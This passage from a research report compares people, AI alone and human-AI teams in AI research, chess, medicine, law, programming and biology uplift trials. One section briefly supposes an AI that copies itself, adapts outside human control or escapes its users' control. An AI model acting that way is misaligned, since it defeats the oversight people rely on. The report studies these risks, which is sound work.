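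The result supports the claim that Opus 5.5 chooses experiments better than these experts do when they rely on their own judgment. An expert who could ask Opus 5.5 what to try next might match it. Jaffe and Sherburn write that the score depends on the tasks, the computing budget, the coding agent and the skill of the experts. The score of 2.3 is therefore not a reliable estimate of what a company would gain by replacing researchers who already consult such models.

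### Can people still be tested without AI?

A ban on AI works only if participants obey it. METR could review recordings, and Epoch AI gathered its teams at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Researchers who recruit participants online have much less control.

In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) checked for AI use among participants in a short survey about drones and privacy, run in July and August 2025. They looked for people who copied questions from the page and pasted in text from elsewhere, or who pasted something for every written answer. They also asked participants whether they had used AI. These checks flagged 8% of participants on Prolific, a recruitment platform popular with academics, and 83.7% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

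Asking people not to use AI may help. When Xu and Malkin did so on Prolific, their checks flagged nobody. That was only four fewer people, in a group of 50, than without the request, so the difference could be due to chance. Asking people afterward was less useful, because everyone on Prolific denied having used AI, including those whose copying and pasting suggested otherwise. On Mechanical Turk, the researchers disabled copy and paste, but they estimated that at least 27.5% of participants may still have used AI. Many of the others gave useless answers, such as "yes" to questions that called for an explanation.

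Xu and Malkin had no way to confirm who had used AI. The checks could have missed people who sent screenshots to a chatbot for a few questions, and they may have wrongly flagged some who wrote their answers in another program.

Other estimates vary widely:

- Stanford Graduate School of Business reported that nearly a third of about 800 Prolific users admitted to using AI in some of their survey work.
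- In *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025), one laboratory reported answers that clearly came from AI in up to 45% of submissions. One participant wrote, "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do."
- *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from online workers. Forty-four had noticed AI-generated ones, and the share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, so some of the others may have missed them.

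Prolific's own researchers reached a more reassuring conclusion about chatbots in survey data. But as Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports, the political scientist Sean Westwood pointed out that the company has a financial stake in the result and that outsiders can't verify it, because Prolific hasn't given them access to its detection tool. The study also used participants with high approval ratings, who may be more careful than most.

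Nearly all of this evidence comes from surveys, where participants gain little from a better answer. A benchmark that pays people for correct answers gives them more reason to use AI secretly. If they do, the published "human" score will partly reflect the AI's performance.

Secret AI use doesn't always raise scores, though. Xu and Malkin included a simple reading question that leading chatbots answered correctly. Only 67.4% of the suspected AI users got it right, compared with 90.9% of everyone else, perhaps because they let a chatbot write their longer answers and rushed through the rest. Secret AI use may therefore make a human baseline too low or too high, and testers can't fix it by relabeling the group "AI-assisted humans".

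Supervision can prevent cheating, but it doesn't make recruitment easier, since some software developers now decline to work without AI. It also can't restore skills that people have lost. In a 2025 study of 19 doctors in Poland, colonoscopies done without AI found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, 28.4% of the time before the doctors began using AI routinely and 22.4% afterward. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) treats this drop as a warning sign that needs testing, because the study compared results before and after without assigning doctors at random. Other changes over the same period, such as a different mix of patients, could explain some or all of the drop.

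A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. Experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more in 28.3% of examinations before they had AI and 27.2% after it was removed. For inexperienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% after its removal. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients and other factors, however, they found no significant change in this group's rate from the starting level.

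The trial is better designed for this question than the Polish study because it observed each doctor in all three periods. But it was small, and some inexperienced doctors did few examinations in the last period, one of them only 14. The margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about five points, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. The two studies don't settle whether routine use of AI weakens this skill, and neither tested programmers or mathematicians.

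If the loss is real, "unaided human" can mean either someone who has never relied on AI or someone who normally uses it but has to work without it for the test. Suppose that an AI working alone found adenomas in 25% of colonoscopies. On the Polish figures, that would be below the doctors' unaided rate before they began using AI and above their unaided rate afterward, even though the AI had not improved. A fixed baseline avoids this problem only for tasks that people did before AI was common. For a new task, the tester has to recruit people now, but can at least report how much they usually rely on AI.

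### Testing people and AI together

In *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) call for more "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI solve a task together. The tester has to specify who the person is, what the person and the AI can each see and do, and how to score the result.

*AI should not be an imitation game*, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's project page, defines the performance of a human-AI team as Y = f(K, L), where K is the computing budget and L is the minutes of human time. The person alone scores f(0, L), the AI alone scores f(K, 0), and the team scores f(K, L). Subtracting the person's score from the team's gives the uplift, and subtracting the AI's score from the team's gives the human contribution.

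The formula measures how much each extra minute of human time adds to the team's score, which a single team score can't show. In the invented test from the start of this report, experts raised the new AI's score from 75 to 82. If six of those seven points came from the first ten minutes of checking, an employer could cut the rest of the checking with little loss, but if most of them came in the second hour, the same cut would remove most of what the experts add. The tester can find this out only by varying how much time people have.

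Kulveit and colleagues propose starting with real software problems and four conditions: people alone, AI alone, people working alongside the AI, and people who hand work to the AI and review it later. They would record the number of problems solved, the time taken, and how often people were right to accept or override the AI's suggestions. They would also test participants without AI before and after the session to see whether working with it had taught them something or weakened their skills, at least in the short term.

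Both groups argue that the usual benchmarks push developers toward replacing workers, and Haupt calls the resulting automation unnecessary and self-inflicted. Researchers improve what benchmarks measure, and a benchmark for AI alone rewards systems that finish the task without help. A model gets little credit on such a benchmark for asking a useful question, admitting uncertainty or helping its user learn. Kulveit and colleagues add that replacing workers with technology can lower wages and increase inequality, while technology that makes workers more productive tends to raise wages and create new tasks.

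Benchmarks plausibly influence what researchers build, but their influence on jobs is harder to establish, because a company that could sell a cheap replacement for workers would have a reason to build one whatever the benchmarks measured. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that economists have seldom studied how leaderboards and benchmark design affect the direction of technology. They also cite figures from Anthropic that fit the theory poorly. The share of tasks that an automatic classifier labeled as helping people rather than replacing them rose from 47% in 2025 to 52%, although most benchmarks still tested AI alone. These figures cover only one company's products, but they suggest that people can use AI as a partner even if developers test it by itself.

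Testing people and AI as a team might even speed up the replacement of people by AI. Kulveit and colleagues urge researchers to publish detailed logs of people working with AI, but logs of experts correcting an AI's mistakes are also good material for training an AI not to make them.

The practical objections are cost and noise. Human testing is already expensive. METR's more than 800 timed attempts took 2,529 hours. Team tests also have to account for how skilled people are at using AI, or a model may score well only because its testers recruited more skilled users. Kulveit and colleagues suggest using simulated people for quick checks. They warn that current simulations probably underrepresent fatigue, bias and the variety of real users, so they would keep real participants for systems close to release.

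The main reason to keep testing AI alone is that some of the most serious risks involve an AI acting without human help. Kwa and colleagues give the examples of a system that develops weapons by itself, or one that copies itself and adapts outside human control. A team's score doesn't show how much its AI can do alone. Two teams might both solve 80 of 100 tasks, one with an AI that can solve 75 alone and the other with an AI that can solve only 10. The first AI could do far more if it escaped its users' control.

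METR gives priority to evaluations that inform judgments about such risks, but its current tasks are nearing the limit of what they can measure. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. Testers would need longer tasks to extend the range, and each human attempt would take days of paid work.

Kulveit and colleagues agree that tests of AI alone should continue. They accept that a self-driving car, for instance, needs thorough testing by itself even though it will share the road with human drivers and people will monitor it. They would use such tests as a first screen that takes few resources, then add team tests before release.

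## Do people working with AI outperform AI working alone?

Chess has the longest record of people and machines playing as teams. In 2005 the PAL Group of Abu Dhabi began sponsoring online "freestyle" tournaments, in which entrants could use any help, including books, grandmasters and chess programs (engines). Many entered as teams of people and engines, while a few let an engine play by itself. The standings therefore give a rough idea of what a person could add to an already very strong engine.

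### Freestyle chess

The PAL Group was also developing Hydra, a chess machine with special hardware, and many people expected it to win the first tournament. Its developers entered two versions, and both finished well behind a team called ZackS in the eight-round main event, according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005).

| Entrant | Who chose the moves | Points out of 8 |
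|---|---|---|
| ZackS | People with ordinary computers | 6.5 |
| Dieb Fritz | An engine alone, on a four-processor server | 5 |
| Hydra Scylla | A 32-processor machine with some human help | 4 |
| Hydra Chimera | A 16-processor machine alone | 3.5 |

Six of the eight quarter-finalists in the PAL-CSS Freestyle chess tournament were grandmasters or international masters working with computers. Dieb Fritz, the last engine playing alone, lost to a grandmaster with a weaker machine. ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) concluded that a grandmaster with a computer was the strongest chess player on the planet. Four days later ZackS won the final, and its members turned out to be two amateurs from New Hampshire.

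People often retell this story as proof that amateurs with a good method can beat both grandmasters and supercomputers. At the time, some spectators suspected that Garry Kasparov was secretly helping the winners. In their own account, *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (Stephen and Cramton, 2005), the winners deny having help from any titled player. They had American ratings of 1381 and 1685, far below master level, and used three home computers.

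They had experience working with engines, though. Zackary Stephen had played more than 10,000 engine games on the tournament's server. They beat grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov in the final with one win and three draws, and the win came from an opening that Stephen had tested in hundreds of engine games. The comparison with Hydra is also weaker than it sounds, because each entrant played only eight games in the main event and Hydra's developers had installed the 32-processor version two days before the start without fully testing it.

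The winners' method does explain how a weak player could help a strong engine. The players usually picked three or fewer candidate moves, either from their own experience or because the engines agreed on them. Each partner then analyzed different lines, and they compared the evaluations of two engines, Shredder and Fritz. When the engines disagreed, the players knew which lines to examine more closely. They also knew which kinds of position each engine misjudged. On move 23 of the decisive game, they rejected the pawn move that almost every engine ranked first and moved their queen instead, because they thought this would force Dobrov to put his own queen on a worse square.

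People could exploit a weakness in engines of that period, which looked only a limited number of moves ahead and could miss a danger just beyond this "horizon." Nickel (2007), in *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, gives an example from the final of the sixth event. A team steered its opponent, a 32-processor machine called Mission Control, into a sharp opening and began an attack that worked only because of a sacrifice six moves later. Mission Control's search did not reach the sacrifice until after the attack had begun, and once it did, Mission Control resigned.

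By then, however, engines playing alone had almost caught up. The second tournament, in 2006, had faster games, and four engines without human help reached its final stage. The organizers lengthened the games for the third tournament to give people more time for analysis. ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007) reports that Mission Control, playing on its own, came first among 112 entrants in the main event of the sixth tournament, in June 2007.

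In the ten-player final that followed, Mission Control came sixth with four points out of nine. Vasik Rajlich, who had written the engine that Mission Control was running, led the winning team, which scored six points. But one of the three entrants that tied for second had used human input in only two of its games. On the freestyle rating list published after the final, Rajlich's team was rated 2740 and Mission Control 2716. Under the standard rating formula, that 24-point lead gives Rajlich's team an expected score of about 53% in games between the two. Mission Control's rating was based on only 17 games, so the true gap could have been larger or in the machine's favor.

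Human-led teams still won occasionally after that. *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) reports that a team led by Anson Williams of England finished first among 30 players. In *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders* (2014), Molina, a participant, warned against reading too much into the standings, because finishing near the top required repeatedly beating the weakest entrants, some of whom missed games or made blunders. Williams's team may therefore have won because it was well organized, whether or not its members improved on the engine's moves.

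### Correspondence chess

Correspondence chess players can think about a move for days or weeks, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation lets them use engines. If people can still add something to an engine, they should have the best chance of doing so in these games, but almost all of them now end in draws.

The share of draws in correspondence chess had already reached 80–90% by 2015, according to ChessBase's *Correspondence Chess* (2015). In the 32nd world championship final, which ended in 2022, one player forfeited nearly all their games. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) reports that the other 120 games produced just one ordinary win. The new champion, Jon Edwards, won two games, one against an opponent who had apparently entered the wrong move by mistake and the other against the player who kept forfeiting.

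The 33rd final ended in August 2025 with 126 draws and ten wins. All ten wins were awarded because one player, the former champion Aleksandr Dronov, died, and the ten opponents who received them shared the title, according to Tani's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2025). As of August 2026, players had finished 54% of the games in the 34th final, all of them draws, according to Tani's 2026 report of the same title.

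In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), Edwards describes a 2017 game in which he played a new move that people and engines had overlooked because it seemed at first glance to lose a piece. He found the idea himself and then confirmed it with a computer. He writes that neural-network engines had made such wins much harder to find in the two years before the article.

His game against Sergey Osipov in the 32nd final shows how little a human could still add to the engines' play. Edwards had a four-step plan to force one of Osipov's pawns down the board, which he says the engines of the time could not foresee. It took him 37 moves to force the pawn forward one square. The next advance would have taken more than 50, and the rules of chess allow a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. Edwards had to try something else, and the game ended in a draw.

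All these draws have two possible explanations. The players may add nothing to their engines, so each game is one engine against another. Or they may still find slightly better moves, but not enough to win, because a side that is slightly worse in chess can still draw. The championship results can't show which explanation is right because every player is allowed to use an engine. A direct test would have a human-engine team play against the same engine alone, on the same hardware and with the same time for each move, from positions that are harder to draw.

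Without such a test, no one can say exactly when people stopped being useful in chess. Some writers on AI put the date at around 2016. The record suggests that the date depended on the time allowed. In games lasting an hour or two, the best engines were close in strength to the best teams by 2007, but Edwards was still finding winning ideas of his own in correspondence games ten years later.

### The 2024 meta-analysis

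Chess is unusual because a game has a definite result and engines improved at it for decades. For other kinds of work, the broadest evidence is still the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. It pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together.

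The teams did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.39. This average hides large differences between experiments:

| Experiments | Team's score minus the better of human and AI (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Making decisions | −0.27 |
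| Creating content | +0.19 |
| People better than AI when each worked alone | +0.46 |
| AI better than people when each worked alone | −0.54 |

Only about a tenth of the results came from tasks that involved creating content, such as writing text or making images, and their confidence interval includes zero. The evidence that teams do better at creative tasks than at decisions is stronger than the evidence that, at creative tasks, they beat the human or AI, whichever does better alone.

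The last two rows matter more for judging superhuman AI. People gained from having AI when they were the stronger partner, but when AI was stronger, as a superhuman AI would be, adding people usually made the results worse.

A small part of the shortfall may come from using the higher of the human and AI scores as the standard. When the two scores are close, chance can push one above the other, which makes the better partner look slightly better than it is. This effect is small when one partner is far ahead, so it is unlikely to explain a shortfall of 0.54.

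These experiments tested older systems. Many used AI that could only classify images or predict a single outcome, and the most recent were published a few months after GPT-4 came out. *AutoAnalysis*, by the same researchers, found a shortfall of 0.35 for generative AI. This suggests that the problem persists with newer AI, but the larger figure doesn't show that teams have become worse, because the two projects cover different experiments.

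### When overruling the AI pays off

A person can raise an AI's score only by changing some of its wrong answers to right ones, and will lower it by changing right answers to wrong ones. Suppose that the AI makes errors at a rate *e*. The person corrects a share *c* of those errors and spoils a share *s* of the right answers. Then

team − AI alone = e × c − (1 − e) × s

The team outperforms the AI alone only if c/s is greater than (1 − e)/e, the ratio of the AI's right answers to its wrong ones. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the person must be more than nine times as likely to change a given wrong answer to a right one as to change a given right answer to a wrong one. If the AI is right 99% of the time, the person must be more than 99 times as likely.

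Two things limit c. The person has to know the answer to some questions that the AI gets wrong, and has to recognize those questions when they come up. Suppose they know half the answers that the AI misses and overrule it in four-fifths of those cases. They then correct 40% of its errors. Suppose also that they spoil 10% of its right answers. Here is what happens to that person's contribution on 1,000 tasks as the AI improves:

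| AI alone | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 120 | 70 | 750 |
| 800 | 80 | 80 | 800 |
| 900 | 40 | 90 | 850 |
| 990 | 4 | 99 | 895 |

The person is equally good at checking in every row. They raise the weakest AI's total by 50 right answers and lower the strongest AI's by 95, because a better AI leaves fewer errors to correct and more right answers to change by mistake. If they accepted every answer, they would match the AI, as in the deference argument. In practice, people may learn to overrule a better AI less often, which would reduce the loss. But the remaining errors may be harder to spot, which would reduce the gain.

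Vaccaro and colleagues describe two experiments that fit this account. In both, the AI alone was right 73% of the time. People identifying birds in photographs were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI's help. People looking for fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with help, four points below the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI.

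Even experts can misjudge when to trust an AI's answer. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* reports a 2023 experiment in which management consultants used GPT-4, now an old model. The researchers designed one business problem to be beyond GPT-4's ability. Consultants without AI got it right 84% of the time, compared with 71% of those who had GPT-4 and 60% of those who had GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. The consultants with AI also finished sooner. More of their answers were wrong, but the answers were rated more coherent, so the consultants had less reason to doubt them.

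On other tasks in the same experiment, which were within GPT-4's ability, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced better results. Both kinds of task looked to the consultants like ordinary work of similar difficulty, so they could not tell from the task alone when to rely on the AI. The experiment compared consultants with and without GPT-4, so it measures uplift but not what the consultants added to GPT-4. Uplift was negative on the problem beyond GPT-4's ability.

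The ZackS players had better signals about when an engine might be wrong. Unlike a consultant using one model for the first time, they could compare two engines' evaluations of the same position, and they knew from thousands of earlier games where each engine tended to go wrong.

### Patients, doctors and lawyers

Some human-AI teams fail before the human has to decide whether to overrule the AI. For the 2025 study *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain short descriptions of medical problems. Participants had to name a condition that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from treating themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Some could ask a chatbot, while a control group used whatever they normally would.

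When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the chatbots' models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, which was no better than the control group. The gap was smaller for the choice of care, at 56.3% for the models alone and less than 44.2% for people using them. Participants often left out details the model needed, and sometimes they left the right condition out of their answer even though the model had suggested it.

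The models in this study, including GPT-4o, date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. The comparison also favors the AI working alone, and a stronger model would not fix that. The AI received a written case that already included the important symptoms, while a real patient has to notice the symptoms and decide which to mention. The 94.9% therefore measures the AI's performance when someone else has written up the case well, and most patients have nobody to do that.

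Whether doctors improve on an AI's diagnosis can depend on who goes first. Kahn (2025), in *The problem with 'human in the loop' AI?*, describes an experiment in which doctors working with ChatGPT outperformed both ChatGPT alone and unaided doctors when ChatGPT diagnosed first and the doctors gave a second opinion. When the order was reversed, the team did worse than ChatGPT alone. A tester who tries only one order may therefore draw the wrong conclusion about whether people are still useful.

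The order also affects how to read an advertising experiment that Kahn, the AI editor of *Fortune*, reports in the same article. Researchers at New York University and Emory University compared beauty advertisements. Those made entirely by AI did best and raised the click-through rate by 19% in an online trial. Advertisements that human experts made and AI then edited did worse than those the experts made without AI.

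The advertising result clearly shows AI alone beating a particular kind of team, but Kahn points out that the researchers did not test whether it also beats people who edit its work. That arrangement was the better one in the medical experiment. The advertising result also depended on what the audience knew, because people who were told that AI had made an advertisement were almost a third less likely to buy the product. A company that has to disclose its use of AI could still be better off with a human designer.

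For law, the available comparison is a test in which the evaluation company Vals AI gave the same legal research questions to lawyers and several AI products. According to Kahn, the lawyers, who could use digital search tools, had a median score of 69%, compared with 74% for ChatGPT and 78% for the best specialist product. The test did not include lawyers using any of these products, so a law firm can't use it to decide whether to have lawyers check the AI's work.

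One firm has already made that choice. Chris Kercher, a litigator at Quinn Emanuel, told Kahn that AI now writes first drafts of legal memos that are mostly better than those junior lawyers used to write. The junior lawyers check the citations, edit the drafts, and remain responsible for any mistakes. Kercher thought senior lawyers often gained the most, because they could quickly tell whether an argument was sound and would work with a particular judge. If he is right, senior lawyers have a high c and a low s. But this is one lawyer's impression, and nobody in the account measured what the checking added.

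### Tasks chosen to need both

The largest recent advantage for human-AI teams is in programming. *CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested 45 experienced programmers and five language models on coding tasks. The models alone solved 0.67% of the tasks, the programmers without AI solved 18.89%, and the two together solved 31.11%.

In the terms used earlier, the uplift is about 12 points and the human contribution is about 30. The researchers' choice of tasks ensured that the second figure would be high. They kept a type of task only if a widely used model solved at most 5% of 20 versions of it and several leading models each solved at most 10% of ten versions, so AI alone was bound to score close to zero on the tasks that remained.

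Luo and colleagues made the tasks hard for AI by leaving requirements vague, putting essential information in diagrams, or using old code with little documentation. They also made the tasks slow to do by hand, with repetitive work and unfamiliar programming tools, and their scoring rewarded speed. Both kinds of difficulty occur in real programming, and participants rated the tasks as realistic. But the benchmark can't show how much of a programmer's working week such tasks take up.

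The uplift is more informative, because AI that could solve almost none of the tasks alone still raised the programmers' success rate by nearly two-thirds. Testing the AI alone would have made it look useless for this work. Luo and colleagues also report that the decisive idea sometimes came from the AI and sometimes from the programmer, so the programmers were doing more than delegating the tedious parts.

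The filter will soon be out of date. A new model may solve many tasks that the models used in the filter could not, and humans will then contribute less on those tasks. If the researchers replace those tasks with ones that the new model also fails, the measured human contribution will stay high however good AI becomes. To track the change, they would have to keep the original tasks as well, or draw new ones from ordinary work without first checking whether AI can do them.

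### How long do teams stay ahead?

In *Cyborg Periods* (2023), Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar divide the history of a field into three periods. In the human period, people clearly outperform AI. In the cyborg period, teams of people and AI outperform either alone. In the AI period, people contribute nothing or make the results worse. At the time, they placed AI alignment research in the human period, programming and visual art arguably in the cyborg period, and chess and Go in the AI period.

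A comment below the essay defines the human, cyborg and AI periods by the best way to spend a $1,000 project budget. In the human period, it is best to spend all of it on people. In the cyborg period, it is best to spend some on people and some on AI, and this would remain true if the price of either changed tenfold. In the AI period, it is best to spend everything on AI, because moving even one dollar to people would make the result worse.

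This is a harder test for people than whether they improve an AI's answers. Suppose that $100 of an expert's time corrects one error, and $100 of extra computing for the AI to try again corrects two. The expert helps, but the whole budget is better spent on computing. Another commenter applied this reasoning to chess and guessed that $1 million of computing would now help an engine more than a human partner would. On that basis, chess could be in the AI period even if Edwards still occasionally finds a good idea.

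The first commenter suggests tracking the share of costs that goes to AI in fields such as financial trading, programming and public relations. But that share can fall even as AI does much more of the work. For example, if the price of AI falls by 90% and a company uses five times as much, its spending on AI halves. Researchers would need to record how much work humans and AI each do, as well as the costs.

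Chess stayed in the middle period for at least 20 years. IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov, then the world champion, in a match in 1997, and in 2017 Edwards still won with an idea that engines had missed. For AI research, by contrast, Cotra guessed that about a year would pass between AI matching unaided people and AI doing better without people.

Other fields may pass through the cyborg period, when human-AI teams outperform AI alone, faster than chess did. Chess engines improved over decades, while general models now improve within months, and each improvement leaves fewer errors for a person to correct. Kulveit and Hadshar think the period could be very short in some fields and that others could skip it. They also think even a short period could be decisive, because teams would be more powerful than people had ever been and would probably make the main decisions about deploying advanced AI.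 Once AI is clearly stronger than any team, it may be too late to change course.

Other fields may stay in the middle period longer, because people know things that the AI does not. A chess engine has access to the whole board, but a model lacks information about a symptom that a patient hasn't mentioned or a business rule that nobody has written down. People can usefully supply such facts even if they are poor at correcting the AI's reasoning. That advantage will shrink where companies connect AI to medical sensors, email and internal records. Kulveit and Hadshar allow that some fields might never reach the AI period. The first commenter was unsure how to classify work in which people still have to tell the AI what they want but it does everything else.

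## What do uplift studies in biology compare AI users with?

Uplift trials in biology compare people who have AI with similar people who don't. Researchers use them to test whether AI could help untrained people use biological weapons to do harm that used to take an expert. The trials measure what the AI adds to the person, whereas an employer deciding whether to keep a person in a team with an AI needs to know what the person adds.

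The main trials in biology have compared AI users with people who had the internet but no AI. They therefore measure how much AI in general has changed what people can do, not what one new model adds.

### How an uplift trial works

An uplift trial is usually a randomized controlled trial, the method medical researchers use to test drugs. Researchers assign participants at random to a group with AI or a control group without it, give both groups the same task, and compare the results. If participants chose their own group, the more skilled ones might pick AI and make it look more useful than it is. Random assignment spreads such differences across both groups, and does so more evenly when the groups are larger.

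The control group shows how people perform without the AI, so researchers have to decide what other resources it can use. Even an "internet only" rule takes some effort to enforce, since search engines now show AI summaries above their results. Researchers also have to choose an outcome to measure, such as answers to exam questions, experts' scores for a written plan, or whether participants have made something that works.

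Few companies had run such trials by mid-2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven AI companies and lists only one, by Anthropic. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other group also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. In groups that small, two or three unusually able people can change the average a lot.

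### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of hands-on work, which took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The research group Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The participants worked alone on five tasks over eight weeks. Three of these, the core tasks, stand in for the main stages of producing a virus.

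An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the control group. The control group could use search engines, online textbooks and YouTube, and could read discussion forums but not post on them. Firewalls blocked chatbots and AI search summaries. The AI group had the same resources plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone had four hours of training in using chatbots before being assigned to a group. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

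Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five in the control group (6.6%). With so few successes, the data are consistent with AI making people anywhere from a quarter as likely to 2.6 times as likely to succeed. Active Site had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the observed rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it does not show that the models were useless.

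The results for smaller steps suggest that AI helped a little. The AI group had a higher success rate than the control group on four of the five tasks, and a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They had not planned this analysis and added it because so few people finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

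Most experts had expected more than the trial found. Specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the control group would complete the core tasks. One of the trial's senior authors, writing for METR, reports that the result led several people to lower their estimates of the current risk. The author also considers the control group's score useful in itself, because experts had disagreed about how well novices could do without AI.

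### Novices on written tests

A study by the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity group SecureBio, with university researchers, found a much larger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology problems to solve at a computer. The problems came from eight sets, and the longest took up to 13 hours. The control group could search the web, while the AI group could also consult several models and compare their answers.

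After adjustment for differences between people and questions, AI raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is the ratio of the odds of a correct answer. The ratio of the accuracies is closer to 3.5.

They also had scores for unaided experts on four of the tests and for models working alone on most of them:

| Test | Novices with AI | Comparison scores |
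|---|---|---|
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41% | Novices without AI 10%, experts 31%, average model alone 41% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 28% | Novices without AI 5%, experts 22% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25% | Experts 33%, best model alone 49% |
| LAB-Bench | 42% | Best model alone 61% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 28% | Best model alone 21% |
| Long-Form Virology | 53% | Novices without AI 58% |

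Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests. The experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so this is still a comparison between AI and unaided people, with the novices passing on the AI's answers. It does not show that expertise no longer matters, because the experts did not have the same models.

The novices often made the models' results worse. On the molecular biology test, novices with AI scored 24 points lower than the best model alone. More than four-fifths of the novices tried to check the models' output, but those who deferred to it more tended to score higher. The clear exception was Humanity's Last Exam, where novices with AI beat even the best model. However, some participants found that exam's questions online, so Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data on it early.

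The study's design is weaker than Active Site's. Ten people without a science background took the written and multiple-choice tests, alternating between working with and without AI in a fixed order. The researchers randomly assigned only the other 47, who had science backgrounds and did the long programming tasks. The results on most of the tests therefore come from a few people answering many questions. This makes the exact size of the gain uncertain, but the small sample is unlikely to explain a rise from 5% to 28% in virology.

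AI adds less when the control group is already well equipped, and the Long-Form Virology result fits this. For this set, Zhang and colleagues gave all the novices the published paper that contained the key method, and the gain from AI disappeared. They suspect that AI had helped mainly by finding the right source. However, they also accidentally left out part of the instructions for this set, so it may not be a fair test.

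### Why the laboratory result was different

The two studies differed in how much the person still had to do after the model had answered. Better AI does not explain their different results, because they used many of the same models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

A novice can get full credit on a written test by submitting the model's answer, but in a laboratory they have to turn that answer into skilled manual work and notice when something looks wrong. Participants in both of Active Site's groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that they needed to see the work done. The deference argument doesn't apply to tasks the AI cannot do at all.

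Novices also have trouble recognizing bad advice. In one of Active Site's tasks, the models often gave incorrect specifications. People with AI asked for materials sooner than the control group, but they asked for the right ones only about as often. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write the questions in biology benchmarks, using technical language. A real novice first has to work out what to ask, whereas the novices in the Scale AI study were given the questions.

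Differences between the users may also have mattered. Some participants in the Scale AI study had experience testing language models, while 40% of Active Site's AI group never uploaded a photograph to a model. But in the cell-growing task, people who used the models heavily were not significantly more likely to succeed than those who used them little.

The scoring widened the gap further, because the written tests gave credit for each question, while Active Site's main outcome required success in all three core tasks. If AI had made people 1.4 times as likely to succeed in all three, about seven people in the AI group would have done so, instead of the five expected without AI. A trial with 153 participants cannot reliably detect a difference of two people.

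The studies suggest that AI in mid-2025 gave novices a lot of knowledge they lacked, but that missing knowledge was not the main obstacle for most of them in the laboratory. This may have changed, since the models are more than a year old. Hong and colleagues also warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. The METR post adds that a trial measures what participants manage to get out of a model, and that people may need months to learn to use it well or to build tools around it.

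### Anthropic's planning trials

Anthropic tests people with more training. In the trial described in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with PhD-level training but no expertise in weapons or defense had 16 hours to write a complete plan for a difficult virology procedure. Graders checked each plan for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make it fail, so a lower score is better.

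| Who wrote the plan | Number of plans | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview alone | 5 | 4.0 |

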